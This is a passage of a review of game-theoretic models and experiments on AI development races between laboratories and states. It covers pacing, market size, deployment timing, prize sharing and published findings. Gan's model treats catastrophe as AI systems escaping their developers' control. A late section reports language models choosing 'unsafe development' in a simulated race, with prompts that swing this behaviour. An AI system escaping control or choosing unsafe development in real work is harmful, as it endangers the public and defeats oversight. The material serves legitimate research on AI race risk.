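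These results concern strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. Between the cutoffs, firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Below the lower cutoff, no threat can sustain permanent pacing. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough and start level at the safety threshold, endless racing is the only outcome.

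In one of the paper's examples from the middle range, a leader at the safety threshold is slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader expects the rival to pace after catching up, it waits. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it expects to earn about 1.5% less by waiting than by racing immediately. The danger and the payoffs are the same in both cases.

Firms that gain enough from their own progress can both earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the safety threshold than by pacing. This form of cooperation exposes the public to a danger that pacing would have avoided. A disaster costs these firms only their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower levels of risk.

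#### Faster safety progress

When safety research advances faster, firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the illustration would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, so firms would keep pace with safety research at some levels of risk where they previously raced.

If the danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, which weakens the incentive to stop. It also makes pacing less of a sacrifice, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect is at least as strong. But when the danger is proportional to the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast.

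Pacing also depends on where the firms begin. Two tied firms that are a little above the safety threshold will pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race on, because waiting would make them lose too much growth and expose them to too much danger. The second column of the table below applies the paper's formulas to the illustration, with a discount rate of 30% and a constant risk above the threshold. Firms will wait longer when the risk is greater, but even at a risk of 9% a year they would race on if safety needed more than 15 months to catch up.

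#### Hidden capabilities

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models in secret and deploy them after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then race for the whole delay before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead that its rival can't close, because neither firm can go faster than full speed. The table's last column gives the longest delay at which the firms can sustain pacing.

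| Yearly risk above the safety threshold | Longest pause that level firms will accept | Longest delay at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 6% | 4 months | 11 months |
| 7% | 8 months | 24 months |
| 8% | 12 months | 42 months |
| 9% | 15 months | 73 months |

At 10% or above, joint pacing can survive any delay. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment. Their calculation assumes that undeployed models pose no danger. If a model could cause a disaster during internal use, a firm that raced in secret would put itself at risk sooner and have less reason to break the agreement.

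### Where the models disagree

The models differ mainly on whether one team can lower the total danger by holding back. In Tan's model, the follower can't, because it faces the same chance of misalignment as the leader. The philosophy teacher's essay also assumes that a side can't lower the danger while its rival is racing, and mutual racing is an equilibrium there too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more capable firm, so a laggard's restraint has no effect, but a leader's can reduce the danger until its rival catches up.

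The effect of a shared prize also depends on this assumption. In the high-danger game at the start of this section, suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 65% whether one team races or both do. With prizes of 8 and 2, a team whose rival races can expect 1.75 by racing too and 0.7 by holding back. Mutual racing is then an equilibrium again, as it is for any division that gives the winner more than the loser. In Tan's model, an unequal split can be enough to restrain the race only because the follower also saves the cost of the investment.

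Which assumption fits better depends on the source of the danger. If every advanced system might escape human control, one reckless project is less dangerous than two, so restraint by either team helps. If the danger comes only from the first system to reach some level of capability, and a rival will reach it just as soon and as carelessly, restraint by one team achieves little.

The models also differ on whether a team can see its rival's choice in time to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses and finds its rival still racing can start again, having lost part of its lead, whereas a state in Tan's model that waits too long has lost for good. Both models could describe the same race at different stages. While systems improve gradually and companies release them often, firms can observe each other and adjust. Near a decisive breakthrough, a single undetected step might determine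 the winner, and Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout concerns that stage.

Finally, the loser's payoff differs greatly between the models. Tan assumes that the loser keeps almost nothing, because the leader would dominate it militarily and economically. In the illustration of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm one year behind still earns about 74% as much as the leader and can keep competing. A firm that would keep that much can risk waiting for evidence that its rival is pacing too.

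In their model, harsher rivalry unexpectedly lets firms sustain pacing at lower levels of risk, because it makes joint racing less profitable. If a rival's year of progress cut a firm's profits by about 15% instead of 10%, the lowest risk at which firms could sustain pacing would fall from 5% to 2.5%. The upper cutoff, above which a leader would slow down even if its rival never did, would remain at 10%.

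## How many laboratories, and how much the prize matters, 2026

Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model each have only two competitors. In 2026, researchers also published three working papers on market structure, meaning the number of firms, the resources each has and the advantage of being early. In all three, competition can push firms to move faster than they would choose to as a group. Only one quantifies how much of the danger comes from the prize.

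### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and, once it arrives, is more likely to cause doom. Adding teams also raised the risk in most versions of the 2013 model.

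An example simpler than their model shows how this can happen. The first firm to build AGI gains 100 if the AGI is safe, and every firm loses 50 if any of them causes doom. If a firm wins, its chance of causing doom equals the share of its resources it spent on speed, so a firm that spent 30% on speed has a 30% chance. If the firms spent everything on speed, AGI would take five years on average. They discount future payoffs at 10% a year.

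Let x be the share that each firm spends on speed, and U the average discounted value of being in the race. Winning now is worth 100(1 − x) − 50x, or 100 − 150x, and a firm that wins gives up U. A firm that moves a little more of its resources to speed is more likely to make this exchange, but its AGI also becomes riskier. Doom leaves the winner 150 worse off than success, and this extra risk counts in proportion to x, because the firm must win before its own AGI can cause doom. The gain and the loss are equal when

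100 − 150x − U = 150x

which gives

x = (100 − U)/300

The less a firm values being in the race, the more it spends on speed. The table shows the effect of dividing the same pool among more firms. The last column repeats the calculation with five times the resources.

| Firms | Chance of doom | Average wait for AGI | What each firm expects from AGI's arrival | Chance of doom with five times the resources |
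|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 19 years | 60 | 17.7% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 16 years | 19 | 27.9% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 15 years | 0 | 33.3% |
| 8 | 34.6% | 14 years | −9 | 35.9% |

When more firms join, each has a smaller chance of winning the prize of 100 but still suffers the full loss from doom. With four firms, the expected gain and loss cancel out. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn call this number of firms the critical market size. Firms expect to gain from AGI if the market is smaller than this, but they race even when it is larger and they expect to lose.

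Firms above the critical size keep racing because dropping out wouldn't protect them. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that doom would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well hope to win. If one of the eight firms in the example dropped out and the others carried on as before, its expected loss when AGI arrived would rise from 9 to 17. States in Tan's suicide region deploy for the same reason.

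#### Extra resources

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. In the example, this happens because firms discount the outcome less when it is closer. If they expect AGI to benefit them, U rises and they take more care, but if they expect it to harm them, U falls further below zero and they have more to gain by ending the race with a win.

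A limit on computing power could therefore reduce risk in a crowded race and increase it in a race between two firms. To choose the right policy, a regulator would need to know the critical size. In the example, this is 2 plus the value of winning divided by each firm's loss from doom. The critical size would be three firms if that loss equaled the value of winning, and twelve if it were a tenth of that value.

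Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris, the researchers also see merit in a government project that puts safety first, because it could encourage private firms to be more cautious. They add that firms may call for regulation out of self-interest, since rules that bind everyone ease the pressure to keep up with rivals.

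### Deploying too early or too late

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or wait one period. A firm that deploys now gets a larger share of the later market, perhaps because its users provide data that improve the system. If the system turns out to be unsafe, it can cause a catastrophe, and the firm pays for part of the damage. A firm that waits can test its system and learn from what happens to its rival.

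Suppose there is a 50% chance that both systems are safe and a 50% chance that both are unsafe, and that testing always reveals which. A firm that deploys early earns 30 in the first period if its system is safe and pays 42 if it isn't, so it expects to lose 6 in that period. In the second period, safe systems share a market worth 100. They get 50 each if they entered together, or 70 for the early firm and 30 for the late one. A firm's average payoff over both periods is:

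| | Rival waits | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 25 | 15 |
| Firm deploys early | 29 | 19 |

Each firm does better by deploying early, whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The race occurs even without a winner-take-all prize, since the late firm in the example still gets 30% of the market.

A race to the bottom is more likely when the two systems share flaws. Starting early helps a firm only against a rival whose system is also safe. If the two systems in the example had independent 50% risks, both would be safe only a quarter of the time. Taking 20 from the rival in a quarter of cases is worth 5 on average, less than the expected loss of 6, so both firms would wait. Real AI systems may well share flaws, because developers build many of them from a few similar foundation models.

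The opposite problem arises when tests are unreliable and the systems are alike. Each firm can learn more from its rival's deployment than from its own tests, without bearing the risk. The firms might earn the most in total if both deployed at once, but one or both wait for the other to go first.

In the general case, the outcome depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. As that probability rises, the firms go from deploying too early to deploying too little. When it is high enough, neither deploys early, which is also best for them jointly. In part of the range where firms race to the bottom, waiting is also an equilibrium, and each firm deploys early only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute these races to a fear of missing out.

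Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability so that the firms' joint interest matches the public's, then reducing the first-mover advantage and the similarity between systems. The right liability is usually less than the full damage, because a firm doesn't receive all the benefits of its technology. For example, if customers gain three times as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay a quarter of the damage. Where policymakers can't change the first-mover advantage or the similarity between systems, they say direct regulation may be justified.

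In the model, firms can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, having learned from the damage. Nobody could learn from an early deployment that caused human extinction, so the finding that firms may deploy too little applies only to disasters that people survive.

### Speed and danger in Gan's model

Gan posted his paper as a preprint in November 2026, and there is no sign that it has been peer reviewed. It covers the takeoff period, in which AI takes over AI research. This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

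Three laboratories each have their own supply of computing power, or compute, which doubles every six months. Each spends 5% on safety research and chooses a fixed share, x, for capability research. Customers use the rest. Quadrupling the compute spent on capability research only doubles its pace, but research also speeds up as the models improve. At a share of 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in the last three. For any other share, its length in months, T, follows from

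2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83√(0.5/x)

Cutting x from 50% to 25% adds only about four months, because a slower laboratory has more compute by the time it reaches each stage.

The danger has two sources. State hazard is the risk of having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard is the risk of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both at every later stage. Gan adds the monthly hazards into a total, H, and calculates the chance of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

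Slowing down gives a laboratory more time to learn about safety before each stage, but the laboratory also spends longer with a dangerous model at each one. The value of a month, V, is the net reduction in H when the takeoff period lasts a month longer. At 50% research, the extra safety knowledge lowers H by about 0.108 and the longer exposure raises it by about 0.026, so V is 0.083, or 8.3%, allowing for rounding. If all three laboratories took one month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

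At the baseline settings, V is smaller at slower speeds because the laboratories have already learned enough to remove much of the danger. A laboratory therefore slows down until another month of delay is no longer worthwhile.

### The racing condition

Every laboratory that survives has a value of B, and the winner also receives a prize of Π (the Greek capital letter pi). With N laboratories, the share of the industry's total value that depends on winning is

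π = Π/(Π + NB)

Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures decisiveness. At the baseline value of 0.075, a one-month lead raises the odds by about 8%, and a one-year lead makes them 2.5 times as high.

Suppose that all N laboratories are level and one of them speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. This has three effects on its expected payoff:

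- The danger rises. Each laboratory contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard, so H rises by V/N and the expected payoff falls in about the same proportion.
- The payoff arrives a month sooner, which raises its present value by the monthly discount rate, r.
- The laboratory becomes more likely to win. Its chance rises from 1/N by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the average payoff, Π/N + B, gives a proportional gain of κ(N − 1)π/N.

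In equilibrium, the loss equals the two gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives the racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the hurdle, the reduction in danger that a laboratory requires before it will accept another month of delay. In the baseline, N is 3, r is 0.25% a month and π is 50%, so the hurdle is 8.25%. It has three parts:

- Discounting, r, adds 0.25%.
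- Ignored hazard, (N − 1)r, adds 0.5%. A laboratory bears only a third of the danger it adds, so it needs three times the reduction to compensate it for the same delay.
- The contest, κ(N − 1)π, adds 7.5%.

If a common rule set the same research share for every laboratory, they would all arrive together, so delay would not affect any laboratory's chance of winning. The rule would also be set to account for the whole hazard. Discounting would then be the only reason against delay, and the hurdle would be 0.25%.

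### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Gan calculates what the laboratories would do under the common rule, and what they would do if he removed only the ignored hazard or only the contest. The 37 months in the second row comes from his formula for T.

| | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
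| Race in which each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even with a research share of 0.06%, the research would be using more compute after 69 months than the laboratory owned at the start, because compute that doubles every six months would have grown almost 3,000-fold. The result depends on that growth continuing for nearly six years. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best common share would be 7.7%, and the risk would be 47%.

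The common rule reduces risk by 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, risk falls from 75% to 12%, a drop of 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. If the laboratories first count all the hazard they add, risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then cuts the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the total. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

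The order matters because the effects of the two forces multiply. The contest makes the hurdle 11 times as high as discounting alone would, and the ignored hazard triples that, so the racing hurdle is 33 times the hurdle under the common rule. Removing either force alone eliminates most of the race, so the 91% is not the prize's share of the danger, with the ignored hazard causing the rest.

#### A smaller prize

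If the prize share falls from 50% to 25% and everything else stays the same, the laboratories spend 8.4% of their compute on research and the risk is 49%. If it instead rises to 75%, they spend 95%, the most they can, and the risk is 81%.

Suppose the three laboratories are worth 600 in total. At a prize share of 50%, the winner gets 400 and each loser gets 100. If the winner gives each rival 50, the payoffs become 300, 150 and 150, and the prize share falls to 25%. The winner would have to give outsiders 200 to reduce the prize share by the same amount. As in the 2013 model, payments to rivals reduce risk more than equal payments to outsiders.

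The hurdle depends on κ and π only through their product, so halving decisiveness has the same effect as halving the prize share. If customers could easily switch to a better model that arrived later, the race would slow just as sharing the prize would slow it. Neither change brings the hurdle close to the common rule's 6%.

#### Less danger

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In this case, a common rule reduces the risk to about 4%. Removing the contest accounts for 69% of the difference if it is done first, 20% if it is done second and 44% on average, so on average the ignored hazard explains more of the gap than the prize does.

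Part of this change comes from how Gan sets κ. He assumes that racing laboratories spend 50% of their compute on research at both levels of danger, then chooses the κ that makes this an equilibrium. When the danger is lower, a month of delay is worth only 1.7%, so a much weaker contest, with a κ of about 0.01, is enough to explain why nobody slows down. A one-year lead would then raise a laboratory's odds by only about 12%, compared with 2.5-fold in the baseline. Data on how much real leads are worth could help show which κ is more realistic.

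The contest matters even less at still lower levels of danger. When the risk at full speed is 15%, removing the contest first closes 35% of the gap. Below about 12%, discounting and ignored hazard alone push laboratories beyond 50% research, so no value of κ fits.

#### What the fit can and cannot show

The three laboratories, the 18 months and the 75% risk come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan assumes the prize share. The size of the contest is then fitted to these inputs and the imposed racing share, so the calibration is not evidence that laboratories race because of the prize. It shows how strong the contest would have to be for them to race at that speed despite such a high risk. If racing laboratories spent 25% of their compute on research instead, the fitted κ would be 0.061 and the risk would be 66%.

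The length of the takeoff period also affects the fit. If it lasted 36 months at full speed, removing the contest first would still close 92% of the gap. If it lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make 50% research an equilibrium, because each month at a given stage would be so dangerous that laboratories would reduce their exposure more by hurrying through it. If κ stayed at 0.075 and the takeoff period lasted 9 or 12 months at full speed, laboratories would race as fast as they could.

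The laboratories in this model also choose their research share only once. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, they can't pause or respond to a rival's lead, so the model can't show whether the threat of a renewed race would sustain restraint.

### Adding laboratories

An extra laboratory's effect on the danger could depend on where its resources come from and how much hazard it adds. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, it takes its resources from a fixed pool, while in Gan's model it brings its own compute. Gan considers two assumptions about the hazard: either the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same and the laboratories divide it, or each laboratory adds a fixed amount. The table uses a prize three times each laboratory's guaranteed value.

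| Laboratories | Hurdle if total hazard is fixed | Research share | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle if hazard per laboratory is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 7.5% |

When the total hazard is fixed, adding laboratories always raises the hurdle, because each laboratory bears a smaller part of the danger it adds and has more rivals from which it can take the prize. A third laboratory raises the risk by 22 percentage points. A fourth adds only 6, because the laboratories reach their maximum research share, and a fifth adds none.

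When each laboratory adds its own hazard, a new rival doesn't change how much of its own danger a laboratory bears. The hurdle is highest with three laboratories, so adding a fourth and a fifth can make each one slow down, but it also adds projects that could go wrong. Five laboratories have the same hurdle as two and choose the same research share, so together they create two and a half times as much hazard. In the cases Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five, total risk rises with each addition.

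A merger that left three laboratories or fewer would reduce the risk whether total hazard or hazard per laboratory is fixed. If total hazard is fixed, merging five laboratories into four would change nothing, because all of them would still race at the maximum share. If hazard per laboratory is fixed, merging five into three would make each of the three race harder, and the industry would be safer only because fewer laboratories were racing.

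### When one laboratory slows down

UChicago Harris reports that if one firm credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize Π is more than N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of laboratories, and speed up if it is less. With three laboratories, the threshold for Π/B is 3, which is also the baseline value, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals. With four, the threshold is 8, so the same prize would make them speed up.

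Larger cuts do make rivals slow down in the baseline, but not by enough:

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Risk | Risk if all three used that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even if one laboratory almost stopped its capability research, it would achieve only about a quarter of what a rule covering all three laboratories would. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each could gain by speeding up again while the others kept their word.

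A common rule could conflict with competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Gan argues that the law should distinguish agreements on research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that exempting the former would be harmless.

### More productive safety research

Suppose the laboratories learned more from each month of safety research. If they didn't change their speed, the risk would fall by the amount in the second column below. In equilibrium, they race faster, which cancels part of that reduction.

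| Productivity of safety research | Risk if research stays at 50% | Research share in equilibrium | Risk in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% |

By speeding up, the laboratories offset between 26% and 34% of the improvement. More productive research removes a larger share of the remaining danger each month, but it also leaves less danger to remove. At the baseline, the second effect is slightly stronger at racing speed, so a month of delay is worth slightly less and the laboratories speed up.

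Less productive safety research also speeds up the race. If productivity were a quarter lower than in the baseline, the laboratories would race at their maximum share, because they would never learn enough by delaying to justify falling behind, and the risk would be 89%. The race is therefore slower when safety research is moderately productive than when it is much more or much less productive.

In Stafford and colleagues' model of two states, making the technology safer could raise the total risk. In Gan's results, the faster race never cancels the whole gain in safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours restraint.

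The benefit of spending more on safety is partly offset in the same way. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the racing share would rise from 50% to 75%, the most the rule would leave for research. The risk would fall to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule on speed also applied.

Gan has to impose these safety shares because his laboratories earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. If they could choose the shares themselves, they would move all their customers' compute into safety. The model therefore can't show whether a race leads laboratories to neglect safety research, which is the main concern in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*.

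He applies the results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee at each company, but it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In the model, such audits could reduce the risk by improving safety work. They wouldn't slow the race, even if Congress made them compulsory, because each laboratory would still gain as much by arriving early.

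### Publishing every finding

If every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, the laboratories would slow down even without a speed limit. Any discovery would move them all forward together, so none could gain a lead by going faster. Each of the N laboratories would have a 1/N chance of winning the prize whatever it did.

Publication would also end the problem of ignored hazard. One laboratory's research would advance the shared frontier by one Nth of what the whole industry could achieve with the same change. It would bring everyone's arrival forward by that proportion and raise the shared hazard by the same proportion. The laboratory's gain from discounting would therefore be r/N for each month the industry saved, and its loss from the added danger V/N. Setting them equal gives

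V = r

which is the same condition as under the common rule. The laboratories would choose an average research share of 0.06% and face a 6% risk. Removing only the reward for arriving first, with each laboratory still working separately, would leave the risk at 12%.

This result requires complete and immediate publication. A laboratory that published three months late would keep a three-month lead, which at the baseline raises its odds against a rival by about 25%. A laboratory that kept some research secret would also gain an advantage over those that published everything, so publication would need to be enforced. Monitoring how much compute a laboratory uses for safety would not have the same effect, because it would not give rivals the laboratory's findings.

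Gan's model also leaves out foreign competitors, who could use the published findings without publishing their own. It doesn't include people who might misuse the findings either, since the only danger it considers is that AI systems escape their developers' control.

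## Evidence from experiments and from the AI market

Gan had to infer the decisiveness of the AI contest from an assumed racing speed. Experiments provide more direct evidence of how people respond to decisiveness and to how a prize is divided, and the AI market provides some clues about how long a lead lasts.

### Changing the prize rule

Cason and colleagues tested their theory of winner-take-all and proportional prizes on 144 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student played three kinds of contest for 20 rounds each, with a new anonymous opponent in every round. Both players began a round with 100 francs of experimental money, worth $2.50, and chose an effort between 0 and 100. An effort of e cost e²/100 francs. The computer multiplied each effort by a random number to get the player's performance, then awarded a prize of 100 francs in one of three ways:

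- The better performer won the whole prize.
- A lottery decided who won the whole prize, with each player's chance proportional to performance.
- The players divided the prize in proportion to performance.

In half of the sessions, the random numbers were between 0.5 and 1.5. In the other half they were between 0 and 2, so luck mattered more. The table compares the students' behaviour with the equilibrium.

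| Prize rule | Luck | Effort in theory | Average effort | Spending in theory | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer wins | Low | 70.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| | High | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| Lottery | Low | 34.6 | 51.3 | 12.0 | 30.3 |
| | High | 31.1 | 46.1 | 9.7 | 24.2 |
| Proportional shares | Low | 34.6 | 45.2 | 12.0 | 22.9 |
| | High | 31.1 | 42.4 | 9.7 | 21.1 |

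As the theory predicts, students tried hardest when the best performer was certain to win. More luck lowered average effort under every rule, although the drop under proportional shares was only marginally significant.

However, the prize rule affected spending less than the equilibrium formulas predicted. When luck was low, moving from a contest that the best performer always wins to proportional shares cut spending by 47%, compared with a predicted 76%. The main reason is that students spent far more than the equilibrium amount in the lottery and proportional-share contests, including 2.5 times as much in the low-luck lottery.

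Students also spent less under proportional shares than in the lottery, although the theory predicts no difference. They spent 24% less when luck played a small role and 13% less when it played a large one.

Cason and colleagues tested whether the students' preferences explained the overspending. Students who disliked risk chose lower efforts, so risk aversion can't explain it. A desire to win explains some of it. In an extra contest with a prize of zero, 58% of the students still paid for a chance to win. The 15 who chose efforts above 60 in that contest also chose efforts about 9 points higher than other students when there was money to win. Dislike of unequal payoffs had no significant effect.

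If competitors want to win for its own sake, part of the prize spread remains even when they split the money equally. The experiment can't show how large that part would be for a laboratory or a state. The loser also never received a fixed share in the experiment, the kind of sharing that weakens competition most in theory.

### Deciding whether to compete

Most race models fix the number of teams in advance. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports an experiment in which people could choose whether to compete. Participants added sets of five two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes. The researchers first recorded the scores of 24 students who had to compete. In the main sessions, another 69 students could either accept $0.40 for each correct sum or compete for $20 against three of the recorded students.

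Each student made this choice six times, three times with a winner-take-all prize and three times with a proportional one. Before choosing, they saw how many sums their opponents had solved when paid for each answer. Some groups included a "superstar", one of the fastest students from the earlier sessions.

| Opponents | Entered for a winner-take-all prize | Entered for a proportional prize |
|---|---|---|
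| Weaker than the student | 91% | 93% |
| Strong, but no superstar | 25% | 43% |
| Including a superstar | 7% | 51% |
| All groups | 41% | 62% |

The proportional prize attracted weaker students without driving away stronger ones. Its entrants solved 1,509 sums, 40% more than the 1,077 solved under the winner-take-all rule. But the prize rule made no significant difference to how many sums a given person solved. The totals were almost equal, at 2,580 and 2,517, when they included the sums that other students solved for $0.40 each, so the proportional prize had mostly moved work into the contest.

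Sharing the prize of an AI race could have a similar side effect. A developer that would drop out of a winner-take-all race against a much stronger rival might stay in if it could earn a share. That would raise the risk in models where having more teams makes the race more dangerous. A fixed share could also attract competitors if any team that entered could claim it, so an agreement to share might need to limit who qualifies.

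The students were also too optimistic. In 36% of the times they entered a contest, they could have expected to earn more by taking the payment for each sum. Only 8.5% of their decisions to stay out were mistakes, in that they could have expected to earn more by entering. Models that assume every team judges its chances correctly may therefore predict too few competitors.

### People in an AI race

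In 2002, Daniel Zizzo published a patent-race experiment in which players competed repeatedly under uncertainty about the technology and the course of the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han cite it as one of the few precedents for their own experiment, in which players can move faster by accepting a growing danger.

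Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the study. Each person played a company in a race against one other participant, under rules adapted from the repeated race of 2019. In every round, safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 unit for the round. If both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

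The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player then risked a setback that wiped out these earnings. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The next table shows how often people chose unsafe development from the second round on. The last column shows the researchers' evolutionary prediction, from *Humans Are More Diverse*, for players who strongly favour strategies that earn more.

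| Maximum risk | People analysed | Unsafe choices | Predicted unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

In theory, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should have almost eliminated unsafe play. It made no detectable difference, although Fernández Domingos and Han had planned the experiment around this comparison. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who always plays unsafe against a safe rival can expect about 12 units, while two safe players can expect 59 each. The model's predictions come closer to the data if it assumes that people copy success only weakly and often try something else, but those settings were chosen to fit the data.

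The researchers added the 10% group later. In a simple comparison, people in this group were significantly more likely to choose unsafe development, but the difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for the pairs they played in and for personal characteristics such as age and nationality. About 69% of the group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

#### The rival's last move

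A rival's behaviour seems to have mattered more than the level of risk. In the main regressions, people who had just played safe had almost twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if their rival had just been unsafe. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development to about 65%. In another regression, of the kind the researchers had planned in advance, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

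The researchers had not planned to test this effect, and the regressions can't prove that one player's move caused the other's. Still, the pattern resembles the ratchet Armstrong and colleagues described and supports using strategies that copy a rival's last move.

#### Falling behind

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, each additional step ahead lowered a player's odds of unsafe play by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and only when the regression also includes the player's first choice. After a round in which only the player was unsafe, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe play.

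Unsafe players move faster, so players who like to take risks are more likely to be in front. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of the habits that led to it. An experiment could separate the two by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

A separate choice among gambles, which measured each person's appetite for risk before the race, did not predict who would play unsafe.

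### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a team that included both researchers had seven language models play the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares 60 records of play from each model with 340 from people. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human rate at 54%, while three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

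The models differed from people more in their sequences of moves than in their averages. A computer program grouped similar sequences and found eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fitted just two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fitted three. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

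The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the distance between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest level of risk and almost never at the highest, so its behavior changed with risk much more than people's did.

Instructions could override all of this. In five of the seven models, changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A developer's choice of prompt could therefore decide the result of such a simulation.

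It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. The researchers tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs 17%. Some of the seven models are far more capable, so these scores may not apply to them.

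The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players increased. The payoffs for each round also changed with the number of players, so these races can't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

### What small stakes can show

Neither AI race study varied how the prize was split, so the results can't show whether a share for the loser would have made anyone more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier tournament experiments in which people often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all or when they had little chance of winning. Those experiments support the direction of the race models' predictions, but they rarely involved a repeated race in which risky choices increase both speed and danger.

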